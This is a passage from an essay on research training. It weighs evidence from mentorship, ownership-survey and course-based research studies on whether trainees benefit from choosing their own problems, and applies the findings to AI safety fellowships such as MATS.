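Statistical controls only partly solve the problem. Ma and colleagues adjusted for how often other scientists cited each protégé, which should account for some differences in ability. But citations also depend on which topics a protégé chose, so the adjustment may also remove some of the effect they were trying to measure.

The distance between a student's thesis and their supervisor's research also doesn't show whether the student chose the problem. Patsali and colleagues point out that some supervisors who want to open a new line of research ask a student to take the risk for them. That student's thesis would look highly independent even though the supervisor picked the problem. Another student might choose freely and still end up close to the supervisor's research, having applied to that lab because they already liked its questions. Many fellows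 are probably like this second student.

### Does choosing make trainees care more?

Studies of motivation come mostly from undergraduate laboratory courses, where researchers have a standard questionnaire for measuring ownership. *The Project Ownership Survey* (Hanauer and Dolan, 2014) presents this questionnaire, which has questions about students' projects and the emotions they felt. Answers to the questions are highly consistent with one another, and the scores distinguish students in research-based courses from those in traditional ones.

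The survey measures how much a project feels like the student's own. One item is "The research question I worked on was important to me", and in another, students rate how well "delighted" describes their experience. Ruth might have scored highly in week three, when she was enjoying the work and hadn't yet doubted the question, even though her mentor had chosen it. A high score is therefore not evidence that the student makes the decisions about the problem.

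Corwin, Runyon and colleagues (2018) gave a version of the survey to 836 undergraduates and also asked how strongly they intended to pursue a research career. Students who felt more ownership had somewhat stronger intentions. The link was 0.21 for intellectual ownership and 0.14 for emotional ownership, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Ownership and course design together explained about 11% of the differences in students' intentions, and adding their intentions from before the course raised this to at least 45%. So the students who cared about their projects were, to a large extent, people who already wanted to do research. Ownership was still linked to intentions after accounting for earlier intentions, but only about 40% of invited students took part, and keen students may have been more willing to answer.

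Corwin and colleagues didn't measure who chose the question, but one comparison comes close. In the first course of a program at the University of Texas, students designed their own inquiries, and in later courses they joined research led by faculty. Students in the inquiry course scored 0.18 for intellectual ownership and 0.22 for emotional ownership, while those in the research courses scored 0.24 for both, where 0 was the average for the whole sample. Career intentions rose by about one point out of ten in the research courses and half a point in the inquiry course, a difference that could be chance. The research courses came later and could last longer, and students who had lost interest may have left by then. Still, designing their own inquiries didn't give students a large advantage in ownership.

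A project on the microbes that live in bean beetles provides the most direct test of choice. Blumer, in *The Bean Beetle Microbiome Project*, describes an early comparison in which each college taught the course twice, once with questions the students devised and once with questions from the instructor. Students' scores for ownership and for seeing themselves as scientists did not differ significantly. Beck, Gerardo and colleagues, in *Effect of Student Autonomy on Student Outcomes in a Multi-Institution CURE*, report on 31 courses at 14 colleges and again found no significant effect of choice on ownership, confidence or scientific identity. ("CURE" stands for course-based undergraduate research experience.)

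This design accounts for students' ability better than the career studies do. The same college taught both versions, so strong students had less opportunity to sort themselves into the one with more freedom, though neither conference abstract mentions random assignment. The abstracts also give no effect sizes, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The choice was also narrow, because every student studied bean beetles. They had about as much choice as a fellow who picks one of three experiments on a mentor's list. The beetle courses therefore provide little evidence about fellows with much more choice, such as a fellow at ERA who brings a question from an earlier career.

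Corwin and colleagues measured three course features and found that ownership was most strongly related to having time to repeat experiments, fix mistakes and revise work after feedback, ahead of collaboration and the chance to discover something new. Ruth had this experience when she noticed the suspicious scores and rebuilt her test set, and it didn't depend on who had chosen the question.

### Does choosing teach people to choose?

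The claim that practice in choosing problems makes trainees better at it matters most for fellowships, but has the least evidence. Patsali and colleagues describe a study by Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama of 188 PhD students in the life sciences. Students whose training encouraged them to explore original subjects were more independent in their choice of research after graduation. This could be because practice builds the skill, or because independent students looked for labs that would leave them alone. Patsali and colleagues also cite research showing that students who want academic careers tend to prefer choosing their own subjects, so preferences differ before training has had much effect.

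Independence after graduation is also different from good judgment, since a graduate can work independently and still keep choosing dull questions. None of these studies tested judgment directly. To do so, researchers would need to ask trainees to judge a set of possible problems before and after training, then compare their judgments with those of experts or with how the problems turned out.

Some evidence suggests that trainees can learn from a good mentor how to choose problems. Ma and colleagues found that students of future prizewinners were more likely to pioneer topics of their own. They suggest that these students picked up knowledge that is hard to write down, including how to select problems and frame questions. Because they matched the mentors, the objection about ability applies less to this result than to their result about topic distance. But they didn't observe what mentors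 taught, and a prizewinner may simply give students more freedom. If their explanation is right, it supports Nanda's idea that a supervisor can lend fellows research taste. It would also mean that a fellow could learn a lot about choosing problems while working on somebody else's.

### What carries over to a fellowship?

The career studies compare decades of work, so they are weak evidence about what a fellow should do for 12 weeks. The most successful trainees in Xing and colleagues' study began on topics that overlapped considerably with their mentors' and moved away over years. A fellow who spends one summer on a mentor's problem has plenty of time to do the same. The extension phase is a more natural time to start moving away, especially for someone who would otherwise spend 15 months on one assigned question. Patsali and colleagues note that scientists tend to keep working on topics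 they already know, so waiting longer may make the move harder.

The beetle courses are closer to a fellowship in length, but their students are very different from fellows, who have competed hard for their places and are probably already motivated. That leaves less room for choice to motivate fellows further. A program that lets fellows choose their problems would do better to justify this as practice in choosing problems than as a way to make fellows work harder.

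The French finding about contacts seems likely to apply to fellowships, perhaps even more strongly, because AI safety is a small field. If a fellow moves far from the mentor's subject, the mentor may not know anyone who works on the new one. Xing and colleagues found that trainees who shared more collaborators with their mentors had more impact, while those who kept writing papers with their mentors for longer tended to have less. These are correlations, and people may be keener to work with a promising trainee. But introducing fellows to a mentor's colleagues takes little effort and doesn't require the fellows to stay on the mentor's problem.

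Citations and prizes carry over less well to AI safety as measures of success. A paper can get hundreds of citations without making any system safer, and a fellow who shows that a popular approach won't work may do more good than one who extends it. Theories of change are supposed to address this, but the data on chemists and physicists include nothing comparable.

A fellowship that ran its own experiment would need roughly 4,400 fellows in each group to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points in who stays in research, like the one in France. MATS plans to take roughly 360 fellows each year. If all of them entered a lottery, a single year's results would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 points. That might be enough to show whether fellows who choose their first problem are more likely to choose their later ones, which is a more direct effect than staying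 in research.

Such an experiment would also need to run for a long time. In the data that Ma and colleagues used, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than their peers for about ten years after graduating, then overtook them. A fellowship that checked on its alumni after two years might wrongly conclude that the better training was less effective.
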